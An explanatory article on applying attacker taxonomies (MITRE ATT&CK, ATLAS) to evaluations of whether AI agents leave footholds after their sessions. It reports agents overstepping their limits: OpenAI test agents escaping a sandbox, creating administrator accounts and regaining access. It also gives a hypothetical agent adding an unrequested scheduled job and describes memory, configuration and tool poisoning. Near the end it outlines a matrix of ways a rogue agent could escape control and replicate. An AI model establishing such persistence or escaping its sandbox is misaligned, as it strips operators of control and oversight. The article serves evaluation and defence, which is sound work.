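# Using attacker tactic taxonomies to test whether AI agents establish persistence

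## What is an attack taxonomy, and what is a foothold outside a session?

An attack taxonomy is an organised catalogue of the things intruders do to computer systems. Security teams use one so that analysts and testers at different companies mean the same thing by the same word. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE began in 2013. Its "Persistence" heading covers the ways an intruder keeps a foothold in a system after getting in.

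That heading now applies to AI agents, which are language models that can act on computers. An agent can write files, create accounts and schedule programs, and some of these may keep working after the agent stops. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

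For example, a company might ask a coding agent to repair a sales report that has stopped updating. The agent finds and fixes the fault. Before finishing, it also creates a scheduled job (a standing instruction to the operating system) to run the report script every night. The job remains after the agent's run ends, and nobody can tell from the job alone whether the agent did anything wrong.

### ATT&CK and its layers

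ATT&CK grew out of exercises in FMX, a research environment that MITRE ran from 2010 on a heavily monitored part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) recount in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the researchers judged themselves by how well they detected documented attacker behaviour, so they needed a list of that behaviour. The attacking team built its scenarios from the list, and the defenders measured their progress against it. ATT&CK was thus used for testing before it became a public reference work, which is one reason to try it on AI agents.

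The first version of ATT&CK, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows networks. MITRE released it to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, then extended it to Mac and Linux in 2017 and to cloud services in 2019. It added sub-techniques in 2020 because some entries had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and its section for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, by the count in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. The top-level headings also change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April splits the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Anyone comparing test results across years needs to know which version the testers used.

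According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of the catalogue's content comes from public incident reports and threat intelligence. A behaviour is usually added after someone has observed an attacker using it.

The nightly job from the example fits into this structure. The top layer is the tactic, the attacker's reason for acting, which here would be Persistence. A technique is a general way of achieving that purpose. One technique under Persistence is Scheduled Task/Job (T1053). Every major operating system can run programs at set times, and an attacker can use this to run hostile code repeatedly. A sub-technique is a particular form of a technique, such as Cron, the usual scheduler on Linux and similar systems. The lowest layer is the procedure, which is what a particular attacker or piece of malware actually did. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), the page for Cron, includes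 a procedure in which APT38, a North Korean hacking group, used the scheduler to create recurring background jobs on a Linux system.

The layers do not form a strict tree, because MITRE treats tactics as labels and one technique can have several. *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), MITRE's page for the technique as a whole, describes attackers using scheduling to run code once or repeatedly, to start a program whenever the machine restarts, or to run something with the rights of a more powerful account. The tactic therefore depends on the purpose. A nightly job is persistence if its author wanted to remain on the machine, and execution if the author only wanted a program to run at two in the morning. An analyst can more or less assume a human intruder's purpose, since an intruder has no legitimate business there, but can't do the same for an agent that somebody gave access to the machine.

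MITRE's definition of the Persistence tactic (TA0003) begins, "The adversary is trying to maintain their foothold." The tactic covers any access, action or configuration change that preserves an intruder's access through interruptions. For example, a restart clears running programs from a computer's memory, and a password change locks out an intruder who has the old password. A second account or an extra login key counts as persistence, as does a hidden program. For an AI agent, the most important interruption is the end of its session.

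### The agent, its sandbox and its session

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent as a configured system with four parts:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompts, stores its memory, gives it tools and handles its credentials. E is the environment the model acts in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. In the example, H is the coding product, E is the company's code and server, and U is the company, acting through the employee who typed the request. All four are relevant to the nightly job. The same model could not have created the job in a harness with no access to a scheduler, and an employee who had asked for nightly updates would have wanted it.

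Tools are the actions that the harness offers the model. In its research environment, OpenAI gave agents a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Each run took place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from everything else. OpenAI built its sandboxes from containers, which are lightweight, walled-off systems created anew for each run, and controlled their network connections separately. Few useful sandboxes are sealed. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI connected the containers to a shared package server called Artifactory. Anything an agent writes to a shared server stays there until somebody removes it, even if the agent's container and the files inside it are gone.

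A session is one bounded run of an agent, with the context, tools and computer it has for that run. The boundary can be hard to place. In *Richard* (2026), a design for a voice assistant on phones, background tasks are meant to continue after the user ends the voice session. *Ring-0 by Default*, a 2026 comparison of coding agents with operating systems, found in experiments that resuming an earlier session restored its scheduled tasks but not its permission setting. "After the session" could mean after the user closes the window, the process stops, the operator deletes the container or somebody cancels the credentials. A job might survive the first two but not the third, so a test result means little unless the testers state which ending they mean.

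A foothold is anything the agent leaves behind that gives access, execution or influence after the session ends. The nightly job gives execution, and an extra login key would give access. Influence is the least familiar type and the most specific to AI. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of every session, so a line added to that file can steer later sessions. The corrected report script also remains after the session, but on its own it isn't a foothold, because it is only the work the company asked for.

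*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems that carry out offensive security work, makes a similar distinction. If the operators rebuild the containers between operations, an attacker who wants lasting control has to alter something the rebuild doesn't reset. "Hard" persistence means changing the application's code or configuration, or planting code on the machine that hosts or coordinates the agents. "Soft" persistence means tainting stored material that the agent will consult later, such as its memories or saved skills. Soft persistence is not deterministic, because the agent may read the planted text and not act on it. Only a few of the systems studied enforced or even recommended rebuilding, so in many of them an attacker would not have needed either kind.

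### Four uses of the word "persistence"

Writers on AI agents use "persistence" in at least four ways, and OpenAI's incident report contains two of them. Its account of the intrusion describes a "persistent" user account on the package server and plugins that gave the agents persistent control of the application. Here the word has ATT&CK's meaning of keeping a foothold. A later heading begins "Persistence is valuable", where the word means working at a hard task for a long time without giving up. Security professionals have long used "persistent" in much the same way as that heading. The APT in APT38 stands for "advanced persistent threat", which means a capable group that keeps at its targets.

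An agent's stamina on a task is somewhat related to whether it leaves footholds. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of taking part in the unauthorised activity could rise with the difficulty of its task and with how much it reasoned. But a high stamina score doesn't measure footholds, because an agent can work on the sales report for two days and leave nothing behind, or create the nightly job in its first minute.

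The third use concerns what an agent carries from one session to the next. Zhu and Cai object to treating this as a single ability. They distinguish the state of a conversation, tasks that can pause and resume, memories of past encounters, learned skills, lasting changes in the environment, and authority, meaning credentials or permission that remain valid after the original exchange. They consider lasting authority a qualitatively different risk from lasting memory, which seems right for the purpose here. A server password that still works next month gives an assistant a means of access. Remembering how the company formats its sales figures is a convenient feature, though memory becomes a foothold when someone plants an instruction in it.

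Finally, some writers use "persistence" for an AI system's resistance to being switched off or replaced. A nightly job that an agent sets up for itself is weak evidence of a step in that direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to civilisational catastrophe, argues that memory, scheduled execution and continuing services can all extend an AI system's activity. None of them requires a desire for self-preservation, because ordinary design choices are enough. An agent could also resist being stopped without leaving a foothold anywhere, by arguing with the person trying to stop it or ignoring a stop command.

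### Who left the job, and on whose instructions?

Three kinds of actor could have put the nightly job on the company's server. One is a human intruder, who might have done it perhaps with an AI model as a tool. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for misuse onto ATT&CK and found AI used in all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. The people behind those accounts chose the targets, so the catalogue applies to them as it does to any other attacker.

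An agent is hijacked when an outside attacker steers it, usually through text the agent reads while working. Suppose a stranger added a comment to the report's code telling any AI that opened the file to schedule a nightly download. The company's agent would then use the company's credentials to create the job for the stranger's benefit.

A misaligned agent acts against the intent of its developer or user without outside direction. The term does not imply malice. The coding agent may add the job just because a report that reruns every night is more likely to look correct when someone checks it. OpenAI calls its agents' conduct in July "misaligned behavior" and also describes it as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. When Scientific American asked the security expert Alan Woodward whether this was an AI running amok, he said no.

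Strom and colleagues built ATT&CK around *external* adversaries who compromise a network and operate within it. A human intruder fits that description. Such an adversary is also behind a hijacked agent, though indirectly, but not behind a misaligned one. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, because traditional security models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

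Testers have to decide what to tell the agent. In a capability test, they instruct it to leave a scheduled job behind and check whether it succeeds. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition that fits this design, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". In a propensity test, they assign the ordinary repair without mentioning scheduled jobs and count how often the agent leaves one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the contrast as what a system can do versus what it tends to do.

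*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) says that existing evaluations commonly confuse what an agent can do with what it does unasked. If a hundred repair sessions leave no scheduled jobs, the agent may have kept to its task, it may not have known how to use the scheduler, or the harness may have blocked the attempt. Telling these explanations apart requires a capability test in the same harness. But passing that test doesn't show whether the agent would create a scheduled job unasked. One agent did so in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), where it created a scheduled task that neither its instructions nor the experiment's success criteria called for.

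Propensity also depends on more than the model. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the model with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of its public ChatGPT product. In Zhu and Cai's terms, H had changed while M stayed the same. A rate of unrequested footholds therefore describes a configured system, and quoting it as a property of the model alone would be misleading.

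### When does the scheduled job count?

The existence of a nightly job does little to show whether an agent has established a foothold. Installing software and administering a machine also create legitimate scheduled tasks, as MITRE's *Scheduled Job* notes in its advice to defenders. Strom and colleagues similarly point out that people log in to accounts all day, and only context can show that a particular login is hostile. For an agent's nightly job, the relevant context is what the user requested, what the company permitted, what survives the session, and who can use it.

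The first thing to check is the request. If the employee had written "fix the report and make it run every night", the job would be part of the work. Users of personal agents routinely ask for scheduled jobs. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a study of agents that keep their state between sessions, gives the example of a user who has the agent check an inbox on a schedule and report urgent mail. "Fix the report" does not ask for a job, but "keep the report up to date" is ambiguous. If a test's task is worded that way, two reasonable people could score the same run differently, and the test won't produce reliable data.

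Whether a job was permitted is a separate question from whether someone asked for it, because an employee can ask for something that company policy forbids, and a company can allow routine maintenance that no one asked for. Technical access is not permission either. The fact that the server accepted the job shows only that the agent's account had the necessary rights. OpenAI's agents, for instance, built a message board that OpenAI never intended, using credentials that OpenAI had issued. Explicit rules would help. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) include an agent's persistence among the things users should be able to set enforceable preferences about, arguing that personal autonomy includes freedom from the lingering presence of agents. Permission can also run out. Zhu and Cai want recurring authority to come with conditions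 for renewal and a way to revoke it, since a job that was acceptable in March may conflict with new policies, or affect new people, by September.

To learn whether a scheduled job survives, a tester has to check after the session has ended, and has to check whether the job runs as well as whether it exists. If the agent created the job inside a container, the job disappears when the operator deletes the container. If the agent created it on the company's server, the entry stays in the schedule but may still do nothing. In one experiment in *Ring-0 by Default*, a scheduled task persisted but did not fire when the coding agent ran without an interactive window. A tester who only read the schedule would have mistakenly recorded working persistence.

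The last question is who can use what the agent leaves behind. If the job runs a script that only the company's administrators can edit, it produces a new sales report and gives nobody else access. If any account on the network can edit the script, anyone with an account can make the job run their own code every night, whatever the agent intended. If the job starts a new agent session with the old instructions and credentials, the agent in effect resumes work without anyone asking it to. A foothold can also be used by someone who didn't create it. In July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

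In one version of the case, the employee asks only for a repair, but the agent also schedules a job on the live server, although company policy forbids agents to schedule anything. The job still runs a week later and starts a new agent session with working credentials. That is an unauthorised foothold, even if the agent meant well. If the same job were in a container that the operator deletes at the end of the run, there would be no foothold, but the unrequested attempt would still count as evidence about the agent's propensity.

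## Which of ATT&CK's persistence techniques apply to an AI agent?

Scheduled Task/Job, the technique that fits the nightly job, was one of 22 that MITRE listed under Persistence in July 2026, when version 19 of ATT&CK was current. Fourteen of the 22 have sub-techniques, 91 in all. The count of techniques changes slightly between releases, and before April 2026 it was 23. The current release is version 20, from October 2026, and Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions to the catalogue as a whole, so the July figure may be out of date.

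Sorting ATT&CK's persistence techniques by the foothold's location is more useful for an AI agent than MITRE's alphabetical order, because location largely determines whether the foothold outlasts the session.

### Where the foothold lives

Fourteen of the 22 techniques involve the operating system or programs on an individual computer. Most of them make a program run again without anyone starting it. The trigger can be a time of day, as with the nightly job, or the computer starting up, or a user logging in. Event Triggered Execution includes 18 sub-techniques with other triggers, such as a screensaver starting, someone plugging in a device, or the programming language Python launching. Other techniques alter software people already use, such as a browser extension, an Office template or an ordinary program. Pre-OS Boot alters the firmware that runs before the operating system loads.

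A few techniques in this group protect a foothold more than they create one. Power Settings involves stopping a machine from hibernating or shutting down, Exclusive Control involves keeping other attackers out, and Traffic Signaling involves hiding a way in until the attacker sends a prearranged signal.

Many of these techniques overlap with a coding agent's ordinary work. Developers keep scripts that set up their tools at login, and MITRE notes that per-user background programs on Macs often install updates or do other developer tasks. An agent that adds an error-checking extension to a code editor has left something that runs whenever the editor starts. An agent is much less likely to leave anything in firmware, since few jobs require changing it and a container normally gives no access to it.

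Five techniques concern accounts and credentials. Create Account covers the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents made in July. Account Manipulation means extending an existing account, for instance with a second login key, a more powerful role, or an extra device that can approve logins. Valid Accounts means using credentials that already work. Modify Authentication Process means changing how the system checks who someone is, and External Remote Services means coming back through a channel built for remote staff. MITRE points out that a new account can give access without any remote-control program on the machine, so a search for suspicious software may find nothing.

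The sub-techniques of Create Account differ by where the account is stored. A local account belongs to one computer, a domain account to the central directory of a company network, and a cloud account to a cloud provider. The agent does much the same thing in each case, but only the local account disappears when somebody destroys the computer.

ATT&CK has one technique for server software, Server Software Component, with six sub-techniques. Databases, mail servers and web servers let developers add components, and an intruder can add one too. A web shell, for example, is a script on a web server that lets an outsider control the server. The plugins that gave OpenAI's agents lasting control of an application in July also fit here. One sub-technique involves VMware's ESXi, which runs virtual machines and is a useful comparison for throwaway containers. ESXi keeps most of its files in memory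 and loses changes to them at a reboot, but software that arrives through its installation bundles survives. Whether a change lasts on such a system depends on which part the intruder changed.

The last group covers containers and cloud services. Implant Internal Image means altering the stored template, or image, from which a company starts its containers or virtual machines. Cloud Application Integration means connecting an application to a company's online services so that it has standing permission to act there. Only these two of the 22 techniques belong wholly to this group, but at least seven sub-techniques under other headings concern containers or the cloud, including extra cloud credentials, extra roles in a container cluster, and jobs that the cluster runs on a schedule. A cluster can also keep a set number of containers running, and MITRE notes that this automates persistence,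 since the cluster replaces any that stop.

### The same agent in four settings

Suppose the company could run its report-fixing agent in any of four places, including a throwaway container and a developer's computer. The operator deletes a throwaway container when the run ends, so only changes made outside it can last. Restarting a container is a weaker interruption than deleting and recreating it, and *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can keep footholds, lists the two as separate events. On a developer's computer, the agent works on a machine that will stay in use after the run, and it often has the developer's own permissions.

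A build pipeline automatically turns source code into finished software, tests it and often installs it on live servers. Many pipelines use a fresh machine for each build, but each build is meant to leave its output somewhere lasting. A cloud identity is an account with a cloud provider that people or software can use, so an agent can hold one without having a computer of its own. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts* entry for cloud accounts, some of these identities exist only in the cloud, while others are synchronised with the company's own directory, so a foothold in one place may also give access to the other.

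The table assumes that the agent has the rights needed for each change, so "Yes" means only that the foothold could outlast the session. The table doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to leave one.

| Where the foothold lives | Throwaway container | Developer's computer | Build pipeline | Cloud identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | No. Jobs, services and startup files go when the operator deletes the container. | Yes. The machine keeps its files and settings, and programs start again at the next login. | Only on a build machine that the company reuses. A fresh machine starts clean. | Only if the identity controls a virtual machine that keeps running. |
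| Accounts and credentials | Yes on a shared service, which keeps its own records. No for an account local to the container. | Yes. New local accounts stay, and so do changes to any online account the developer can manage. | Yes. A credential that the agent creates elsewhere during a build can work after the build ends. | Yes. An extra key or role stays with the provider and may work from any computer. |
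| Server software | Only if the agent can change a server outside the container. | Yes for a server on that computer, or one the developer administers. | Yes. A component that the agent adds to a build can go live with the rest of the software. | Yes, if the identity can administer a hosted server or database. |
| Containers and cloud services | Only if the agent can alter the image, or reach the cluster or cloud account. | Yes, if the computer holds credentials for the image store or the cloud. | Yes. Building and storing images is often the pipeline's job. | Yes. The identity may be able to schedule containers or connect applications. |

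If an agent can write to the image its containers start from, deleting the container after every run doesn't guarantee a clean start, because the next container can include the agent's changes to the image. MITRE observes that an altered image can provide lasting access if the company's tools always fetch the latest version.

The developer's computer allows the widest range of footholds, and these tend to have broad access. Programs that start at login generally run with the user's permissions, and extensions often inherit the permissions of the application they extend. An editor extension that an agent installs for a small fix may be able to read everything the developer can open in the editor.

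The table also suggests where a tester should look. When an agent runs in a throwaway container, the container's startup files can show what the agent tried to do, but finding lasting access means searching the shared services the agent could reach. A tester examining a cloud identity may have no disk to search, and has to compare the provider's lists of keys, roles and connected applications from before and after the run.

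### One technique, several purposes

The tactic label for a change depends on why the agent made it, which the change's location alone doesn't establish. Logging in with credentials that already work is the standard example of a technique that serves several tactics. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) lists four purposes for it: getting into a network, staying there, gaining more powerful rights, and avoiding detection.

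The examples on that page show that attackers use valid accounts for many purposes, and only nine of the 68 mention persistence or keeping access. The hacking group Volt Typhoon relies mainly on valid credentials for persistence. The Iranian group APT33 used them to get in and gain higher privileges, and members of the Carbanak group used bank employees' credentials to send themselves millions of dollars. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity network, the Sandworm Team used valid accounts to gain privileges, move between machines and establish persistence.

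Two of the 68 entries involve AI. In a breach of Mexican government systems, an attacker had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, log in to machines and services with stolen credentials. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attacker used harvested credentials against internal databases and other systems across several networks. MITRE's short entries show that both campaigns used the technique, but neither gives persistence as the purpose, so an analyst can't tell from the technique number alone whether they belong under that tactic.

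The sales report raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agent finds a database password in an old file and uses it to fetch the missing figures. It has used a valid account, perhaps without permission, but if the session ends there, it has left nothing behind. A human intruder could write the password down and return in a month, but once the agent's context is gone, a later session can use the password only if the agent saved it or sent it somewhere, or if the later session finds it again. If the agent copies the password into the report script so that tomorrow's report works, it has made a normal (if careless) repair, but it has also put a credential where anyone who can read the script can use it.

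Some techniques include a purpose in their definitions. Power Settings covers someone who stops a computer from sleeping in order to extend access to it, but an agent might change the same setting so that an overnight calculation can finish. Exclusive Control covers an intruder who blocks the route they used to get in, and an agent asked to repair a vulnerable server will block the same route if it succeeds. The machine's records could look identical for the intruder and the agent.

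In a capability test, the tester supplies the purpose, so if the agent is told to keep access to a server and adds a login key to do so, "persistence" is a fair label. A propensity test has no such instruction. The tester can still record the added key and file it under Account Manipulation with little argument, and the key may be a foothold whatever the agent intended. But calling it persistence in MITRE's sense is a conclusion about what the agent was trying to do, which needs other evidence, such as the wording of the task, the agent's reasoning if it is available, and what happened to the key later.

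Tactic labels also change for reasons unrelated to attackers' behaviour. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) notes that attackers did not start acting differently when MITRE split Defense Evasion in April 2026. The Valid Accounts page, which MITRE edited two weeks after the split, still uses the old name. Chen and colleagues include hijacking a program's normal execution in their seven categories of persistence, but MITRE's July list has no technique of that name under Persistence. A test record labelled "TA0003" is hard to reinterpret after such changes unless it also describes the action and gives the ATT&CK version.

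### Footholds that ATT&CK was not written for

Nearly all of the 22 techniques work by making a program run or letting someone log in. An agent can leave text that influences a later session without doing either. Before April 2026, the platforms in MITRE's matrix included Windows, Linux, containers and several kinds of cloud service, but not AI agents. Version 20 added techniques that deal with AI. Rees mentions one for prompt injection, which means steering an AI system through text that it reads. That technique describes how an attacker takes control of an agent, but not where anything remains afterwards.

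An agent's memory is one such place. The report-fixing agent might store the sentence "this company wants its reports scheduled every night", and a later session might read it and create a job on a different server. No program is waiting to run between the two sessions. If the user deletes the first job but leaves the memory, the agent may create another.

A closer match for instruction files in ATT&CK is Unix Shell Configuration Modification, which covers changes to the scripts that a command line runs whenever someone opens it. An instruction file loads automatically in a similar way, but a model may not act on what it reads, whereas a command line executes each line as written. A tester can check a startup script by restarting the system and seeing whether the program runs. To check an instruction file, the tester has to run repeated sessions with and without the added line and compare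 how often the behavior occurs.

Agents can also leave notes for other agents. The message board that OpenAI's agents built could carry information from one run to another, and so could a comment in a shared code repository. The agent that uses the note may run on a different model and have its own legitimate credentials. No account is transferred and no hostile program starts, so most of the evidence that analysts look for when using ATT&CK would be missing. Some notes are ordinary documentation rather than footholds, such as one that only records which table holds the sales figures.

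Testers could stretch existing techniques to fit, filing an instruction file under Event Triggered Execution and a poisoned memory in an online service under some kind of account misuse. The first is somewhat reasonable, but it would hide whether a program executed the text or a model chose to act on it, and these require different checks. Catalogues written for AI systems do have entries for agent memory and configuration. ATT&CK's Persistence list also doesn't name the kind of foothold described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which was a running copy of the attacking agent.

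### What can "coverage" mean?

Test designers often want to state how much of ATT&CK their tests cover. The usual figure is simple. If the tactic has *N* techniques and the tests touch *k* of them, then

coverage = *k* / *N*

A suite with one test for each technique in the July 2026 list would cover all 22 techniques but only 14 of the 91 sub-techniques, about 15 per cent, because each test covers at most one sub-technique. For Event Triggered Execution, a test that uses a Windows screensaver counts the same as one that uses Linux shell startup scripts, though a coding agent on a Linux server could use only the scripts. The coverage percentage also changes when MITRE revises the list, even if the tests stay the same.

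A more serious problem is that every technique counts equally, however often attackers use it. An entry in ATT&CK usually means that someone has observed the technique, but it doesn't include how often. The 68 examples under Valid Accounts don't provide a rate either, because they depend on which intrusions somebody discovered, investigated and published. Actual use can be very uneven. Volt Typhoon relies mainly on valid accounts, so a set of tests that covered every other persistence technique would score 95 per cent and miss that group's main method.

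What a tester would like to know is the share of an agent's actual footholds that the tests address. If *pᵢ* is the fraction of its footholds that are of kind *i*, that share is

Σ *pᵢ*, summed over the kinds of foothold that the tests include

The two figures can differ widely. In an invented example, 1,000 repair sessions leave 60 footholds: 40 lines in instruction files, 15 scheduled jobs and 5 extra login keys. A suite that tests every ATT&CK persistence technique except Scheduled Task/Job has 95 per cent coverage but addresses only the 5 login keys, or 8 per cent of the footholds. A suite that tests only Scheduled Task/Job and Account Manipulation has 9 per cent coverage but addresses 20 footholds, or a third. Testing all 22 techniques would still address only 20, because none of them covers the lines in instruction files.

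The values of *pᵢ* have to come from watching a particular agent do ordinary work in a particular setting, because the catalogue doesn't give them. They will probably differ between a coding agent on a laptop and one with a cloud identity. Until someone has measured them, a high coverage figure is evidence that the designers worked through MITRE's list thoroughly, but not that they tested the likely behaviour. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, reports a similar problem with detection rules, where high technique coverage can mask gaps.

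A coverage figure also doesn't show where the tests were run or when testers checked for footholds. Testers could write a good test for each of the 14 operating-system techniques, run them all in containers and check for footholds only after deleting the containers. Every model would score zero on all 14, even one that had tried to persist in every test. The list is less useful as the denominator of a safety score than as a way to find places a tester might have forgotten, such as scheduled jobs in a container cluster or an extra device on an account.

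## What do taxonomies written for AI agents add?

ATT&CK's persistence list has no good place for a line in an agent's memory or a note that one agent leaves for another. Newer catalogues cover such things, but they differ on where the threat comes from. In MITRE's ATLAS, an outsider attacks an AI system. In a loss-of-control matrix from 2026, the agent itself is hostile. In ATX-1, nobody is hostile, and the agent does something it is able but not authorized to do. Google DeepMind's July 2026 roadmap also starts from ATT&CK's tactics and adds its own.

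### ATLAS and footholds in AI systems

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, including a Persistence tactic, AML.TA0006. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July release of the catalogue's data, repeats ATT&CK's point that the adversary's foothold survives restarts and changed credentials, but adds that the adversary keeps it "via AI artifacts or software". Artifacts include models and training data.

The tactic includes nine techniques. Two involve altering models or poisoning training data, which a coding agent doing repairs would rarely be able to do. The other seven concern what an agent reads, remembers or uses. "RAG" in the table stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

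| ATLAS persistence technique | What the attacker changes | Added | Evidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication | The model's output, so that it repeats the attacker's instructions to other models | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| RAG Poisoning | Documents that the system searches | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | The agent's memory, or a conversation it will continue | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
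| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Standing instructions, knowledge sources or tool settings | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Emails, shared documents or support tickets that an AI will read later | October 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Data that the agent fetches through an honest tool | November 2025 | Feasible |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | The tool's description, code or replies | March 2026 | Realized |

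MITRE introduced the evidence labels in September 2025. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

In September 2025, ATLAS added its first 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to AI agents. They were developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and maintains an open-source matrix of attacks on them. Four concern persistence: context poisoning, its two sub-techniques, and changes to an agent's configuration. The others include finding out how an agent is set up, collecting credentials through it, and using its tools to send data out.

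Context poisoning has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread. Many assistants save a memory when the user asks them to, so an attacker who can get text into the model's context may be able to make it save a false one, which then affects later sessions. A poisoned thread affects the agent only until that conversation ends, but a conversation can run over several sessions, and in a shared workplace channel one person's message can change how the agent treats everyone else. Whether a poisoned thread is a foothold depends on how testers define a session. If they count the whole thread as one session, the poisoning does not outlast the session.

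The technique Modify AI Agent Configuration covers changes to the instruction file, which previously had no technique number. According to MITRE, such a change can persist beyond a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. MITRE also lists the technique under Defense Evasion, because the altered setting may be one that required the agent to ask a person before acting.

Tool poisoning is the only one of the seven labeled Realized. In the supporting case, an email tool can send a message exactly as asked while adding the attacker as a hidden recipient. The tool's code adds the recipient, so the attack works however well the model resists malicious instructions. Installed copies can keep doing this after the package is gone from the public listing, much like the altered programs in ATT&CK.

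Which entry applies depends on how the text reached the agent. If an attacker plants a false record in the company's database and the agent fetches it with a legitimate tool, that is Tool Data Poisoning. If the tool itself generates the false record, it is Tool Poisoning. If the record got into the database through a public web form, Prompt Infiltration may apply as well. A tester who finds a strange sentence in an agent's memory can't choose among these without tracing where it came from.

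ATLAS classifies some likely footholds under tactics other than Persistence. An instruction that waits for a future event comes under Defense Evasion. Deploy AI Agent, in which an attacker launches an agent inside the victim's systems, comes under Execution. MITRE notes that the agent's autonomy "also represents a loss of control for the adversary", which is about as close as ATLAS comes to describing a misaligned agent.

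All seven techniques involve an adversary. Memory fits well if a stranger's comment in the code gets the report-fixing agent to remember that every report should have a nightly job. If the agent saves the same sentence unprompted, there is no adversary, even though the stored text is identical. The Memory label then describes the kind of foothold but, like ATT&CK's labels, not the purpose behind it.

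MITRE has also begun to build exercises from the catalogue. The first scenarios it mentions use prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots (MITRE, 2026). It plans to add such exercises to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks.

### ATLAS in use: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines and message through WhatsApp, Slack and other services. Users can extend it with "skills", add-ons from a marketplace called ClawHub. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model dated 4 February, sorts threats to the project by ATLAS tactic and puts three under Persistence. An attacker might publish a malicious skill, take over a popular skill and push a harmful update, or tamper with the agent's configuration.

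OpenClaw's draft gives all three persistence threats supply-chain technique numbers, which ATLAS files under Initial Access rather than Persistence. This was reasonable for the two skill threats, since the entry for tool poisoning, which explicitly includes skills, didn't exist until the end of March. Even now, MITRE suggests that a skill that only delivers ordinary malware may be better described as a supply-chain compromise. The configuration threat's label, "Supply Chain Compromise: Data", is harder to explain, because Modify AI Agent Configuration had already been in ATLAS for four months. ATLAS also had an entry for context poisoning, but none of the three threats concerns the agent's memory.

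So a program that searched the draft for ATLAS persistence numbers would miss the three persistence threats that a human reader would find. Shared numbers make documents comparable only if people apply them in the same way, and the maintainers of a widely discussed agent and the catalogue's editors applied them differently.

The risk ratings also depend heavily on the assumed attacker. OpenClaw rates configuration tampering as a Medium risk because the attacker needs local access, even though file permissions are the only protection. Needing local access gives some protection against an outsider, but an agent running directly on the user's machine already has it, so the main reason for the lower rating does not apply to a hijacked or misaligned agent.

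The rating for malicious skills has also changed, from Critical in the February draft to High in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*. The draft based its rating on limited review and the lack of a sandbox. *Persistence* must be the later page, since it lists a malware-scanning service as working and the draft described that service as in progress. Skills still run with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox.

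MITRE also studied OpenClaw that month. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on. In the accompanying report, MITRE (2026) suggests that the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may come from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as from low-level bugs. If so, the configuration file deserves more attention than its place in OpenClaw's draft suggests.

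### A matrix for agents that have turned on their operators

In 2026 a security practitioner who had led cybersecurity at a growing company for several years drew up a matrix of techniques a rogue agent might use to escape its operator's control permanently. The author treats the agent as an insider threat, like an employee who uses existing access against the employer. The author assumes that the agent's goals conflict with its developer's and that it is at least as capable as the best current models, but doesn't cover how it became misaligned. The matrix doesn't assume a fixed set of permissions, so each technique applies only if the agent has the access needed.

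The matrix has six tactics, in rough order of escalation: Discovery, Defence Evasion, Resource Acquisition, Exfiltration, Replication and Persistence. An agent might use several at once. The end point is an agent that can copy itself on computers nobody is monitoring. Persistence comes last here, but sixth of 16 tactics in ATLAS. A human intruder usually wants a foothold to do something else later, such as steal data, while in this matrix staying in operation is more or less the goal.

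Each technique has a description, evidence, possible countermeasures and one of four capability labels:

- **Full:** agents have completed the technique from start to finish.
- **Partial:** agents have performed part of it.
- **Theoretical:** other writers have proposed it as a possibility.
- **Proposed:** the matrix's author has proposed it.

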